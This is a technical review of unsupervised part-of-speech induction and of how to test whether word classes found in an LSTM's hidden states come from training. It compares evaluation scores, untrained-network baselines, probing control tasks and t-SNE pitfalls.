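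Scores on different tag sets are not comparable. Guessing gives 50% accuracy with two equally common tags, but only 14% on the Wall Street Journal test, which has 45 tags. An accuracy of 85% at telling verbs from nouns may therefore be a weaker result than 68% on all 45.

Clusters can also be very pure but incomplete, as in the character-level network of Hiebert and colleagues. Dickson (2023), in *Review of Unsupervised POS Tagging and Its Implications on Language Acquisition*, describes the same pattern in a simple theory of how children learn word classes. In this theory, words that appear between the same two neighbours, such as "the" and "is", form a group. These groups are accurate, but each word class is split across many small groups.

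All three measures count the tags as the right answer. Christodoulopoulos and colleagues also tried a score that needs no tags and is higher when words in the same cluster can replace one another, as "red" and "blue" can in "the red ball". The trained tagger did worse on this score than Brown clustering. They attributed this to the tags marking purely grammatical classes, while whether one word can replace another also depends on meaning. A sensible grouping could therefore score low against the tags because it is partly based on meaning.

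### Counting words or counting occurrences

re-PCA produces one point for each word, so the natural score counts each word once. POS induction systems usually count occurrences, which gives common words more influence. The choice can even change a cluster's name.

In the earlier text of 100 word occurrences, "the" appears 80 times and "dog", "cat", "eat" and "see" appear five times each. Suppose an algorithm puts "the", "dog" and "cat" in one cluster and "eat" and "see" in another. If we count each distinct word once, the first cluster is a noun cluster with "the" as its one mistake, and the accuracy is 4 out of 5, or 80%. If we count every occurrence, it is a determiner cluster in which "dog" and "cat" are the mistakes, and the accuracy is 90%.

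To compare re-PCA with published systems, a researcher would assign every occurrence of a word to that word's cluster, then score the occurrences. This sets a ceiling below 100%, because a word with several parts of speech gets only one cluster. If "back" occurs ten times, six as an adverb, three as a noun and once as a verb, at most six can be right. The ceiling for a whole corpus is the share of occurrences that have their word's most common tag. In the Wall Street Journal corpus, words with several tags make up 55% of occurrences. If 85% of those occurrences had their word's most common tag, the ceiling would be 45% + 0.85 × 55%, or about 92%.

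So far, this ceiling has not been the main obstacle. Letting a word have several tags allows an algorithm to tag ambiguous words correctly, but it also allows more mistakes. *Modelling the Lexicon in Unsupervised Part of Speech Induction* (2014) tested models on several languages, and the one with the highest average many-to-one accuracy was an approximation that gives each word a single tag. Gupta and colleagues list scores for two systems by the same researchers, 80.2% for a word-based one from 2012 and 79.5% for one from 2014 that tags each occurrence separately.

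### POS induction systems and their scores

Brown clustering, which Peter Brown and colleagues at IBM published in 1992, is still the usual baseline. It puts each word in one cluster and predicts each cluster from the one before it. The algorithm starts with the most common words in separate clusters and repeatedly merges the two that can be combined with the least loss of information about which cluster follows which. Merging "eat" with "buy" loses much less than merging it with "the", because "eat" and "buy" have similar neighbours.

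Hinrich Schütze's 1995 method is closer to re-PCA. He counted each word's left and right neighbours, compressed the table of counts with singular value decomposition, and clustered the result. He tested the method on a different corpus, so it has no score comparable with those below. In 1998, Redington and colleagues clustered the 1,000 most frequent words by the two words on either side, without the compression. Dickson reports that their groups also resembled parts of speech.

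When Christodoulopoulos and colleagues compared seven systems published over nearly 20 years, the older, simpler ones did at least as well as the newer ones. Brown clustering took about ten minutes on the Wall Street Journal corpus, while the slowest system took about 40 hours on 16 processor cores. The researchers also used typical words from the Brown clusters to start a second model, which reached 76.1%. Zhou and colleagues list this figure under "Brown", but ACL's *POS Induction (State of the art)*, a list of published results, shows that it belongs to the combined system.

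Later systems replaced counts with neural networks. Tran, Bisk and colleagues (2016), in *Unsupervised Neural Hidden Markov Models*, started from a hidden Markov model, in which a hidden class generates each word and each class depends on the previous one. They used neural networks to compute the probabilities of the words and classes, then added a network that reads each word's letters and an LSTM that reads all the earlier words in the sentence.

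In *Mutual Information Maximization for Simple and Accurate Part-Of-Speech Induction*, Stratos (2018) trained two classifiers to give a word the same label. For "had these keys in my", one classifier receives only "keys", including its spelling, and the other receives only the two words on each side. Both could match by giving every word the same label, so the training also rewards using many different labels.

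Gupta and colleagues clustered mBERT's vectors for single occurrences of words. Their full method adjusts the compression of the vectors and the clusters together, so that each compressed vector moves closer to the cluster centre it probably belongs to. Zhou and colleagues used vectors from ELMo, which contains LSTM language models that read the text in both directions. Their system picks a tag for each word based on these vectors, then tries to reconstruct the word from the tag, using features such as endings and capital letters.

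These are scores on the Wall Street Journal corpus with 45 clusters, counting occurrences:

| System | Access to spelling | Many-to-one | One-to-one | V-measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-means on GloVe word vectors (Stratos) | no | 32.6% | – | – |
| Brown clustering (Tran and colleagues) | no | 68.2% | 49.9% | 63.0 |
| neural hidden Markov model with LSTM (Tran and colleagues) | no | 65.1% | 52.4% | 60.4 |
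| the same, with letters | yes | 79.1% | 60.7% | 71.7 |
| two classifiers, without letters (Stratos) | no | 65.6% | – | – |
| two classifiers, with letters, average of ten runs | yes | 78.1% | – | – |
| k-means on mBERT (Gupta and colleagues) | pieces of words | 72.4% | – | – |
| adjusted clustering of mBERT | pieces of words | 77.6% | – | 72.5 |
| the same, with word endings | yes | 79.5% | – | 73.9 |
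| ELMo with spelling features (Zhou and colleagues) | yes | 83.2% | 65.8% | 77.6 |

(Stratos gives 65.6% for Brown clustering, probably because of differences in how the researchers prepared the text.)

The table mostly covers older work. Recent work called "unsupervised tagging" often addresses a different task. *Unsupervised Cross-Lingual Part-of-Speech Tagging with Monolingual Corpora Only* (2026), for example, uses machine translation to carry tags over from a language that already has them. It doesn't need existing translated texts, but it does need tags in the first language, so its accuracy can't be compared with the scores in the table.

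Access to words' spelling adds 14 points to Tran and colleagues' many-to-one accuracy and a similar amount to Stratos's. Without it, three quite different methods all score between 65% and 68%.

The nearest neighbours of single words help explain GloVe's low score. Stratos found that the nearest neighbours of "made" included "making" and "brought", but also "that", "they" and "but".

Zhou and colleagues also found evidence that it helps to record what a word changes, as Chater and Conkey did and as u does. They subtract the neighbouring word's vector from the current word's to remove the context the two share. Without this subtraction, many-to-one accuracy on their development set fell from 83.2% to 81.3%.

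### A fair target for re-PCA

The fair comparison for the 2020 network is with systems that also did not use spelling and learned only from the Wall Street Journal corpus of about a million words. Those systems score about 65–68% on many-to-one accuracy and 60 or more on V-measure. The mBERT and ELMo systems learned from far more text.

If clusters from re-PCA scored clearly above Brown clustering, the network would have learned something about word classes that is hard to extract from pairs of neighbouring words. A lower score would be harder to interpret, because the network might have learned less, or the information might be in u but in directions that PCA and k-means miss. A probe trained with labels could help to distinguish these explanations. Running Schütze's method on the same text would supply the comparison with neighbour counts that the 2020 paper lacks.

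The finer classes may be the hardest to recover. Gupta and colleagues found that plain k-means on mBERT often confused singular with plural nouns. Their full method did so less but still mixed up the verb tags. The 2020 plots do separate VB from VBZ, but a distinction visible on one chosen component can disappear when an algorithm uses dozens of components at once.

### Whether recurrent networks form clusters at all

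Clustering is only useful if the vectors form groups. Researchers at Graz University of Technology and their colleagues tested this on artificial languages, where the correct groups are known exactly (Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues, 2023, *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*). They began with regular languages. A language here is a set of strings, and it is regular if a machine with a fixed number of states can decide which strings belong to it. For example, a machine that recognises strings with an even number of 1s needs two states, one for an even count so far and one for an odd count.

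They trained recurrent networks, including LSTMs, on 59 such languages and recorded the internal vectors and the machine's state after each symbol. For LSTMs, they joined h and c into one vector. They then clustered the vectors and used entropy to measure how much each cluster mixed states, much as homogeneity does.

In the 1,350 networks that were at least 80% accurate, a classifier trained with the correct states separated the states perfectly 91% of the time. k-means, which had no labels, produced perfectly pure clusters in 58% of the networks when allowed eight times as many clusters as states. The networks often seem to use several groups of vectors for one state. Another algorithm, mean shift, was perfect in 1,331 networks, but it sometimes made about 1,500 clusters from 2,500 vectors. As Muškardin and colleagues point out, high accuracy is trivial with that many clusters, for the same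 reason that single-word clusters get a perfect many-to-one score.

The clusters also became purer as the networks learned. For LSTMs, the correlation between accuracy and the mixing of states during training was −0.96.

In a later version of the study, *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden-State Vectors and Semantic Structures*, Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2024) added context-free languages, which are more complex because they allow nesting of any depth, as in balanced brackets. Clustering accuracy fell substantially, and they conclude that clustering is not a reliable way to simplify networks that process natural language. One likely reason is that no fixed number of states is enough for unlimited nesting. The network has to keep track of every level of nesting still open, so its vectors spread over more and more positions.

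This warning applies more strongly to c and h than to the word averages of u. A vector that describes a whole unfinished sentence has to distinguish a huge number of situations, while a language has only a few dozen parts of speech. Averaging u removes much of what varies from sentence to sentence. The Graz networks also learned to classify strings rather than to predict the next word, but their results are still another reason to run HDBSCAN on the averages of u.

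## Checking that training produced the structure

In a footnote to the 1990 paper, Elman passes on a warning from Tony Plate that averaging a recurrent network's states can make words of one class look alike even if the network has learned nothing. The state after a word depends partly on the earlier words, and words of one class tend to follow the same words. For example, "llama" and "goat" both often come after "the", so if an untrained network's state after each of them keeps a trace of "the", their averages will resemble each other.

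re-PCA also works on averages, so the same doubt applies to the 2020 result. The verb–noun split might have been there before the first training step.

### Word averages in an untrained network

The effect is easiest to derive for a linear recurrent network with random weights:

h(t) = W h(t−1) + V x(t)

Here x(t) is all zeros except for a single 1 that identifies the current word, so V x(t) is simply that word's column of V, a random vector. If the memory starts out empty, applying the equation repeatedly gives

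h(t) = V x(t) + W V x(t−1) + W² V x(t−2) + …

Now average this over all occurrences of a word w. The first term is always the word's own random vector, v_w. The average of x(t−1) is a list, p_w, of how often w follows each word in the vocabulary. If "llama" follows "the" in half of its occurrences, the entry for "the" is 0.5. With q_w as the same list for the word two places back, the average is

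m_w = v_w + W V p_w + W² V q_w + …

The vector v_w has nothing to do with grammar. But W V p_w is a random projection of p_w, and random projections roughly preserve distances when the vectors have enough dimensions, so words that follow similar words get similar second terms. The averages therefore already contain the left-neighbour counts that POS induction systems use, and such counts were enough to separate nouns from verbs in Chater and Conkey's toy grammar.

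Some researchers build word vectors this way on purpose. ERCIM, a European research consortium, describes a method called random indexing, in which a program gives every word a sparse random vector. Each time a word occurs, the program adds the random vectors of the neighbouring words to a running total for that word.

PCA can find the classes even though the vectors v_w are random. Suppose a vocabulary has 2,500 nouns and 2,500 verbs, and h has 1,000 numbers. The columns of V have length 1, and W rotates every vector and halves its length. Nouns follow "the" half the time, and verbs follow "to" half the time. Otherwise the two classes follow the same mix of words, and every word is common enough to have an accurate average.

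The average noun and the average verb are then 0.5 × 0.5 × 1.41 = 0.35 apart, while the random vectors of any two words are about 1.41 apart. But the random vectors spread over all 1,000 directions, so they contribute a variance of about 0.001 in a typical direction and 0.002 in the most variable one. The difference between the classes lies along one direction, where it contributes 0.177² = 0.031. The first component would therefore separate nouns from verbs. Within each class the scores would have a standard deviation of only 0.03, so the two groups would not overlap, even though the component accounts for 3% of the variance.

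Real text is less regular, because nouns differ in which words come before them. But preceding words could also help with the finer distinctions in the 2020 plots, since base-form verbs often follow "to" and plurals rarely follow "a".

### From the linear network to u

An LSTM isn't linear, but before training it is often close. Its starting weights are usually small, so the inputs to σ and tanh are near 0, where σ(z) is about ½ and tanh(z) is about z. The equation for u becomes roughly

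uₜ ≈ ½ C xₜ

xₜ includes the current word's embedding and the previous c and h, which hold traces of earlier words. These traces enter u through the weights in C, so recording u instead of c doesn't remove them. The average of u for a word is therefore again a random vector specific to that word plus a random projection of the words before it.

If the weights on the old memory are tiny, u depends almost entirely on the current word, so the averages are nearly unrelated random vectors. With larger weights, the approximation fails, and the effect of a preceding "the" may vary with the current word. That could weaken the resemblance between words of a class but would not generally remove it.

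In an untrained LSTM, Plate's effect should be stronger in c than in u, because c also receives about half of the old memory directly. Shibata and colleagues found parts of speech more clearly in u, which is weak evidence that their result isn't due to Plate's effect alone. The evidence is weak because c in a trained network also accumulates a lot of other information, such as nesting depth, which could obscure the parts of speech.

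### Elman's check on single occurrences

Plate's remedy was to cluster single occurrences and check that each is closer to other occurrences of the same word than to those of different words. This was true of Elman's vectors, which rules out one kind of accident, where the averages look orderly even though each word's occurrences are scattered among those of other words.

But an untrained network can pass the same test. In the example with 5,000 words, the vectors for two occurrences of the same word after entirely different histories are about 0.82 apart, because W shrinks the contribution of earlier words. The vectors for two different words are at least 1.41 apart, even with identical histories.

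Plate's effect can also shape the upper branches of such a tree, where words join into classes. Many clustering algorithms join groups by the average distance between their members. The average squared distance between the occurrences of two words equals the squared distance between the words' averages plus the variance within each word. An algorithm that uses this distance therefore still depends on the averages, so it is still subject to Plate's effect.

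Elman had separate evidence that the network had learned the statistics of its text. Its predictions had an average cosine similarity of 0.916 with the actual frequencies of the possible next words. But the classes in the hidden states could still have existed before training.

In another experiment, Elman replaced "man" with an invented word, "zog", in a new set of 10,000 sentences and ran them through the trained network without further training. In the resulting tree, "zog" had the same relationship to the other words as "man" had had. "Zog" had not appeared in training, so the weights from its input digit presumably still had their random starting values. If so, its resemblance to "woman" and "boy" must have come from the words before it. Elman compares this to people guessing the meaning of a new word from context, but by Plate's argument, a network with random weights should give a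 similar result. Running the "zog" sentences through such a network would show how much training added.

Elman's tree had a separate branch for verbs that never take an object, which suggests learning. An untrained network's averages can reflect only the current word and earlier ones. In Elman's templates, verbs such as "think" and verbs of perception both follow nouns for humans, so the preceding word does little to distinguish them. They differ in what follows, since only the perception verbs take an object. This evidence is not conclusive because some verbs belong to several templates, but it suggests a useful test of whether other networks also separate classes that differ mainly in the words that come after them.

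### Four comparisons

Four comparisons would show where the verb–noun split in the 2020 network came from. Each repeats the analysis with one ingredient missing:

| Data for the second PCA | If verbs and nouns still separate | If they no longer separate |
|---|---|---|
| u from an untrained LSTM | averaging can produce the split without learning | training created the split or made it much larger |
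| the trained input embeddings | the network learned the split and stores it with each word | the split in u depends on context |
| counts of neighbouring words | simple word statistics already contain the split | the network found something that these counts miss |
| u from an LSTM trained on shuffled text | the split comes from something like word frequency | the split depends on word order |

Shibata and colleagues report none of them. An untrained LSTM would have been the easiest, because it only needs to be run over the text. The later grant report compares histograms of u before and after training, so an untrained network's vectors were available at some stage of the project. Since the result depends on the random weights, a researcher should repeat the test with perhaps ten sets of weights and compare a score such as V-measure as well as the plots.

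The embeddings matter because u depends directly on the embedding of the current word. If the embeddings already separate verbs from nouns, as they do in one of Musil's translation networks, the LSTM layer may do little more than pass the distinction on. The network would still have learned the distinction, but finding it in u would be less interesting, since one could find it in the embedding table without running the LSTM.

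Neighbour counts will almost certainly separate the parts of speech to some degree, because Brown clustering uses similar statistics and does fairly well. The useful measurement is how much better u matches the tags than the counts do. A tie wouldn't rule out learning, because the network could have learned exactly those statistics. Counting left and right neighbours separately helps, because an untrained network's averages contain information only about the left ones. A distinction that appears in u and in the right-neighbour counts, but not in the left-neighbour counts, would therefore be evidence of learning.

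Shuffling the whole corpus gives every word the same expected mix of preceding words. In the linear network, this makes all the terms after v_w the same for every word, so Plate's effect disappears, apart from sampling noise. Shuffling only within sentences is milder and preserves topics, because "pie" still occurs in the same sentences as "cherry". If a network trained on these shuffled sentences still separates verbs from nouns, topic or frequency could be the reason.

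A researcher can also run shuffled text through the network trained on normal text. Any part-of-speech structure that remains in the vectors comes from the word itself and the trained weights. The rest came from the preceding words, although some of the loss may occur because scrambled input puts the network in unfamiliar states.

### Recurrent networks before training

Researchers noticed structure in untrained recurrent networks soon after they began clustering hidden states. Kolen (1994), in *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space*, reexamined networks that learn the Reber grammar, a small artificial grammar. Earlier researchers had reported that a trained network's hidden states formed clusters matching the states of the grammar, and had attributed this to training.

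Kolen drew random weights for a network with two state values, ran every valid Reber grammar string of up to eight letters through it, and found that the states clustered by the last two letters. Those letters determine the grammatical state in the Reber grammar, so the clusters matched the grammar even though the network was untrained.

This happens because each new letter squeezes the range of possible states into a smaller region. Different letters send the states to different regions, and earlier letters determine where they land within each region. The same pattern appeared in a second type of network, in which each letter also changes how the network transforms its memory. An LSTM resembles that type in one respect, because its forget vector depends on the current word. Kolen concludes that such clustering is "a property independent of its training".

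Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková bound this effect in *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*. If each step multiplies the distance between any two states by at most C, where C is less than 1, and the state has N numbers between 0 and 1, then two histories that share their last r symbols lead to states at most Cʳ√N apart. With 16 numbers, C = 0.5 and five shared symbols, the bound is 0.125, while the maximum possible distance is 4. Small starting weights shrink distances in this way.

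They also measured how useful the untrained clusters are. They ran a sequence through a network with random weights, grouped its states with k-means, and counted which symbol came next from each group. Those counts then served as a predictor for new data. For comparison, they used a variable-length Markov model, which predicts from the last few symbols and looks further back only where that helps. One sequence came from measurements of a chaotic laser. The other used an artificial language with nesting, in which every 1 needs a matching 3 and every 2 a matching 4, as in "1243". These are the prediction errors, on a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing evenly among the four symbols gives 1:

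| Predictor | Laser | Nested language |
|---|---|---|
| variable-length Markov model | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| clusters from an untrained network | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| trained network | 0.14 | 0.52 |

On the laser data, training added little to what the random network already provided. It helped more on the nested language (best possible error about 0.48), because a few recent symbols aren't enough to track the nesting. Tiňo and colleagues recommend always comparing a trained network with these simpler predictors to see how much it has learned.

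This does not yet produce parts of speech, because untrained states group by recent symbols. In English text, occurrences of "llama" would form one cluster and occurrences of "goat" another, with no reason for the two clusters to be near each other. Grouping them into a noun class requires either training or averaging.

*Organization of the state space of a simple recurrent network* (Čerňanský, Beňušková and Makula, 2007) compared the same kind of network before and after training on artificial sentences with nested structure. According to the summary in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, the untrained states grouped by the individual words the network had just read. After training, they grouped by word categories and subcategories. In both cases the network's predictions resembled those of a variable-length Markov model, but training changed the units from words to categories.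 The result holds for shallow nesting, about as deep as people can handle.

This is the closest evidence that learning to predict creates grammatical classes in a recurrent network. But it concerns the states at individual occurrences of words, so it doesn't show what averages from the untrained network would have looked like.

### Probes on untrained LSTMs

Zhang and Bowman (2018) provide more evidence in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*. They trained LSTMs on several tasks, including language modelling and translation, and left one untrained, with random weights between −0.1 and 0.1. They then trained probes on Wall Street Journal text to predict each word's tag from each LSTM's vector for that word.

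They varied how many labelled sentences the probe received. As a baseline, they also gave each word its most common tag in the labelled text, with no network at all. The table shows some of the accuracies, using the lower of the two LSTM layers:

| What predicts the tag | All labels | 1% of labels |
|---|---|---|
| word's most common tag | 89.9% | 81.8% |
| random embeddings | 90.2% | 79.1% |
| embeddings from a left-to-right language model | 90.1% | 88.5% |
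| untrained LSTM | 93.7% | 74.5% |
| left-to-right language model, 1 million sentences | 94.5% | 91.8% |
| language model in both directions, 63 million sentences | 96.7% | 94.8% |

With all the labels, the untrained LSTM scores only 3 points below the strongest model in the table. Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe was memorising which combinations of neighbouring words go with which tags. To test this, they trained other probes to identify a nearby word from the vector. The untrained LSTM did better at this than every trained one. Training seems to replace some of the information about which words are nearby with more general information about syntax.

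With 1% of the labels, the probe can't memorise as much, and the gap grows to 20 points. The untrained LSTM falls below its own random embeddings, probably because the traces of neighbouring words act as noise when there are few examples. This suggests that tags aren't among the most prominent differences between its vectors, since a few hundred sentences should otherwise have been enough to find them. For single occurrences, training therefore makes parts of speech much easier to find. The result may differ for re-PCA, because averaging removes most of the noise from neighbouring words while keeping their typical pattern.

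With few labels, trained embeddings score 9 points higher than random ones, close to the limit of about 90% for a method that always gives a word the same tag. The LSTM layer of the left-to-right model adds another 3 points. If the 2020 network is similar, much of the verb–noun split in u is probably already in its embeddings.

The lower layer did better on tags than the upper one in the untrained LSTM, as in most of the trained networks. The lower layer's advantage is therefore not enough to show that training teaches it to specialise in parts of speech.

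### Probes with random labels

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) changes the labels instead of the network. Its control task gives each word one random tag for all of its occurrences, so "llama" might always be a preposition. A probe can do well on this task only by recognising each word and memorising its label. The paper defines selectivity as the probe's accuracy on real tags minus its accuracy on random ones.

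On the first layer of ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so it was barely better on the real task but far better at memorising. Zhang and Bowman's probes also had a hidden layer of 1,000 units, which helps explain the high scores on their untrained LSTM.

Hewitt and Liang also compared ELMo's layers with an untrained LSTM. These are the results for the linear probe:

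| Vectors | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| untrained LSTM on ELMo's embeddings | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The probe predicts real tags hardly better from ELMo's second layer than from the untrained LSTM. But it is much worse at memorising words from the second layer, so it must be getting the tags from something more general than word identity. The untrained LSTM is also only partly untrained, because its input came from ELMo's trained embeddings. ELMo computes these from spelling, and they already contain information about parts of speech. Zhang and Bowman's LSTM used random embeddings, so it is the better one to copy for an untrained control in re-PCA.

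*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks look unlike natural language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real text, but a control task gives it the same label everywhere, which rewards memorising. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges the assumption that accuracy on random labels depends only on the probe. That accuracy fell substantially when the researchers replaced a trained transformer with one that had random weights. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly one can encode the labels given the vectors, which avoids having to tune the probe for selectivity. Researchers still use control tasks, for example in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025).

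re-PCA trains no probe, so memorised labels can't explain its plots. A researcher could still shuffle the tags among the words to measure how much separation arises by chance, but this could not replace an untrained network. In the example with 5,000 words, the real classes would separate cleanly and the shuffled ones would not, although the network had learned nothing.

### Interpretable features from random transformers

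The same problem has reappeared with sparse autoencoders, a newer unsupervised method. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's internal vectors from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few for each vector. Researchers hope that each direction, or feature, corresponds to something the model has learned.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the method to Pythia, a family of transformers with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on the original models and on versions with random weights. For 100 features from each autoencoder, another language model wrote a description of the text that activates the feature. They then tested how well each description predicted where its feature was active.

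In many settings, random models scored about the same as trained ones, especially among the larger models. To check the scoring, Heap and colleagues fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each word's embedding, and the scores fell almost to chance. So the descriptions for the random models were accurate, but the features they described existed without training.

Features from the random models tended to respond to a single token (a word or piece of a word), while those in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens. Heap and colleagues suggest that the usual scores don't measure how abstract a feature is, and they recommend routine comparisons with random models.

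A part of speech covers thousands of words, so by this measure the verb–noun component is much more abstract than a single-token feature. Such breadth is normally a good sign, but for re-PCA it isn't evidence of learning on its own, because averaging can turn traces of single words into a class-wide pattern, as it does in the linear network.

Heap and colleagues also tested a random model with Pythia's actual starting weights and another with new random weights drawn with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. The second model's results were closer to those of the trained model. An untrained control for the 2020 network should include both versions. With small starting weights, u depends mostly on the current word, which could make Plate's effect look negligible. Weights as large as the trained ones would push more values of u towards −1, 0 and 1, as in the trained network, and would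 probably let earlier words affect u more. If neither random network separated verbs from nouns in its first component, averaging would be unlikely to explain the split.

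## Words with more than one part of speech

re-PCA gives each word a single average, which suits "llama" better than "walk". Suppose nouns lie at −2 on the verb–noun component and verbs at +2, and "walk" is a noun in 60% of its occurrences and a verb in 40%. Its average is 0.6 × (−2) + 0.4 × 2 = −0.4, and no actual occurrence of "walk" lies anywhere near that value. On a plot, the word would look the same as an adverb that always scores −0.4.

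The two uses of "walk" give it a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 × 4² = 3.84 along this component, almost as much as the variance of 4 between equal numbers of pure nouns and pure verbs. But re-PCA leaves out this variance because it is within a single word. The finer classes have the same problem, because "walks" can be a plural noun (NNS) or a third-person verb (VBZ).

### How common these words are

In the Wall Street Journal text, the 14% of distinct words with more than one tag make up 55% of occurrences. For the Brown corpus, a more varied collection of American English, Jurafsky and Martin report that 15% of distinct words have more than one tag and make up 67% of occurrences. These figures include words with any pair of tags, such as the verb tags VB and VBP for "eat", so they overstate how many words can be both nouns and verbs.

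Li, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Word class flexibility*, counted only words used as both nouns and verbs. They treated all forms of a word as one word, which had to occur at least ten times, with at least 5% of its uses in the rarer class. In English, 24.8% of words that are mainly nouns also serve as verbs, and 47.2% of words that are mainly verbs also serve as nouns. In Czech, the figures are only 0.4% and 1.1%, so Musil's Czech embeddings largely avoided the problem of words with both uses.

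Most English words are used mainly as one part of speech. Yatbaz, Sert and Yuret (2014), in *Unsupervised Instance-Based Part of Speech Induction Using Probable Substitutes*, report that 93.69% of occurrences in the Penn Treebank have their word's most common tag. This is the highest accuracy possible for methods that give each word one tag. About 15% of occurrences belong to words that they consider highly ambiguous. A word with two tags is highly ambiguous if the rarer tag covers more than about 14% of its occurrences. One such word is "offer", which is a singular noun 399 times and a verb 139 times.

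Most word averages are therefore close to a real use. Weighting all words equally also helps re-PCA, because ambiguous words are a minority of the vocabulary. Leaving out rare words raises their share, though, because a word must occur at least twice to have two tags.

### Three uses of "that"

Shibata and colleagues also looked at the separate occurrences of one ambiguous word, "that", which has three main uses:

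| Similar to | Example |
|---|---|
| if | she said *that* it rained |
| this | *that* llama is asleep |
| which | the llama *that* escaped |

The researchers took the vector u at each occurrence in the raw-text network, plotted the vectors in two dimensions with t-SNE and coloured them by use. The occurrences clustered by use but did not separate completely. The researchers report no score for the separation.

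Complete separation may be impossible because this network processes text from left to right, so u at "that" can't depend on later words. In "the claim that she made", "that" is similar to "which", while in "the claim that she lied" it introduces what was claimed. If the earlier text is the same, u is identical in both cases.

The LSTM might also produce the partial grouping with little learning, because "that" often follows a verb such as "said" in the first use and a noun in the third. Repeating the plot with random weights would test this.

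Other LSTMs also distinguish between uses of a word. Aina, Gulordava and Boleda (2019), in *Putting words in context*, trained a language model with three LSTM layers in each reading direction. They then trained probes to recover two vectors from the network's output vectors at an ambiguous word. One was the word's own embedding, and the other was the average embedding of the substitutes people had suggested for the word in that sentence, such as "program" and "series" for a television "show".

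In the first layer, the recovered vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.84 with the word's embedding and 0.61 with the substitutes. The embedding's own similarity to the substitutes was only 0.45, so the LSTM had added information about how the word was used. Aina and colleagues judged from examples that noun and verb uses were easier to tell apart than different meanings, such as "studio" as a room or a company.

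But the word's embedding still had a strong influence. The embedding of "show" was closest to those of verbs such as "demonstrate" and "indicate", even though "show" is often a noun. In the 2020 network, u also depends on an embedding that is the same every time the word appears, so u may not fully reflect how the word is used in a given sentence.

### What t-SNE distances can show

t-SNE first converts the distances between vectors into neighbour weights. For a given point, the weight of another point at distance d is exp(−d² / 2σ²), divided by the sum of this quantity over all the other points. The program chooses σ separately for each point, so that each has about the same effective number of neighbours. It then moves the points around the plane until the weights there match the original ones as closely as possible.

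*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows that adding the same constant to every squared distance does not change which plots t-SNE can produce. The constant multiplies every term in a weight by the same factor, which cancels out.

For example, suppose two occurrences of "that" are 1 apart if they have the same use and 3 apart if they don't. Adding 100 to the squared distances, 1 and 9, changes the distances to 10.05 and 10.44. The groups are now barely distinct, but t-SNE can draw exactly the same plot as before.

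This could easily matter for u. If each occurrence has its own random variation spread over 1,000 numbers, that variation adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance. Clear groups on a t-SNE plot could then account for only a small part of the variation in u.

t-SNE can miss clusters that exist in the data. Earlier theoretical work showed that sufficiently well-separated round clusters appear in t-SNE plots, but Bergam and colleagues made two clusters disappear from a plot by adding a single point at the centre of the data. The overlap in the "that" plot therefore doesn't prove that the uses overlap in u. A better test would be to find the nearest neighbours of each occurrence using all 1,000 numbers, and count how often they have the same use as that occurrence.

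### Separating the word from its class

Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, measured how much of a word's vector depends on the word, on its class and on the combination of the two. They averaged the vectors for each word separately in each class, then split each average into four parts:

M(word, class) = μ + α(word) + β(class) + γ(word, class)

The grand mean μ is the average over all words and classes. The word effect α is a word's mean over its classes, minus μ. The class effect β is the mean of all words in a class, minus μ. The interaction γ is whatever remains, such as anything specific to "walk" as a verb.

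Here is an example with two words, two classes and three numbers per vector:

| | Noun | Verb | Mean of the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| walk | (−2, 4, −1) | (4, 4, 1) | (1, 4, 0) |
| offer | (0, 0, 1) | (2, 0, −1) | (1, 0, 0) |
| mean of the class | (−1, 2, 0) | (3, 2, 0) | μ = (1, 2, 0) |

Subtracting μ from the means gives α(walk) = (0, 2, 0) and β(verb) = (2, 0, 0). The effects for "offer" and for nouns are the same with the signs reversed. Without an interaction, the vector for "walk" as a verb would be (1, 2, 0) + (0, 2, 0) + (2, 0, 0) = (3, 4, 0). But the actual vector is (4, 4, 1), so γ(walk, verb) = (1, 0, 1). The other three interactions are (1, 0, 1) or its negative.

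To compare the sizes of the effects, we add up each one's squared lengths over the four cells. The word effect and the class effect each contribute 4 × 4 = 16, and the interaction contributes 4 × 2 = 8. Their shares of the total are 40%, 40% and 20%.

Houghton and colleagues also measure overlap, the share of one effect's squared length that lies in the directions of another. Here the word and class effects don't overlap, because one uses only the second number and the other only the first. The interaction uses the first and third, so its overlap with the word and class effects together is one half.

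In real text, chance differences between sentences add noise to each average, which would inflate the interaction. Houghton and colleagues therefore split the occurrences in half and compute each effect in both halves. They use the dot product of the two estimates as the effect's squared length, so independent noise cancels on average. In simulations with a true interaction share of 10%, the method typically recovered about 10%.

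The same trick could reduce the rare-word noise in re-PCA by computing the covariance between word averages from two halves of the text. Words that occur only once would have to be left out.

### An artificial language with known effects

Houghton and colleagues first tried the method on small networks trained on artificial languages. Each language had 60 words, four classes and 400 contexts, and each word appeared 24 times in every class. To get the probabilities of the next token, they took a weighted sum of a word effect, a class effect, an interaction and a context effect, and applied a softmax. They varied the weights, setting some to zero, and trained networks with one hidden layer of 8 to 256 units, for a total of 37,800 runs.

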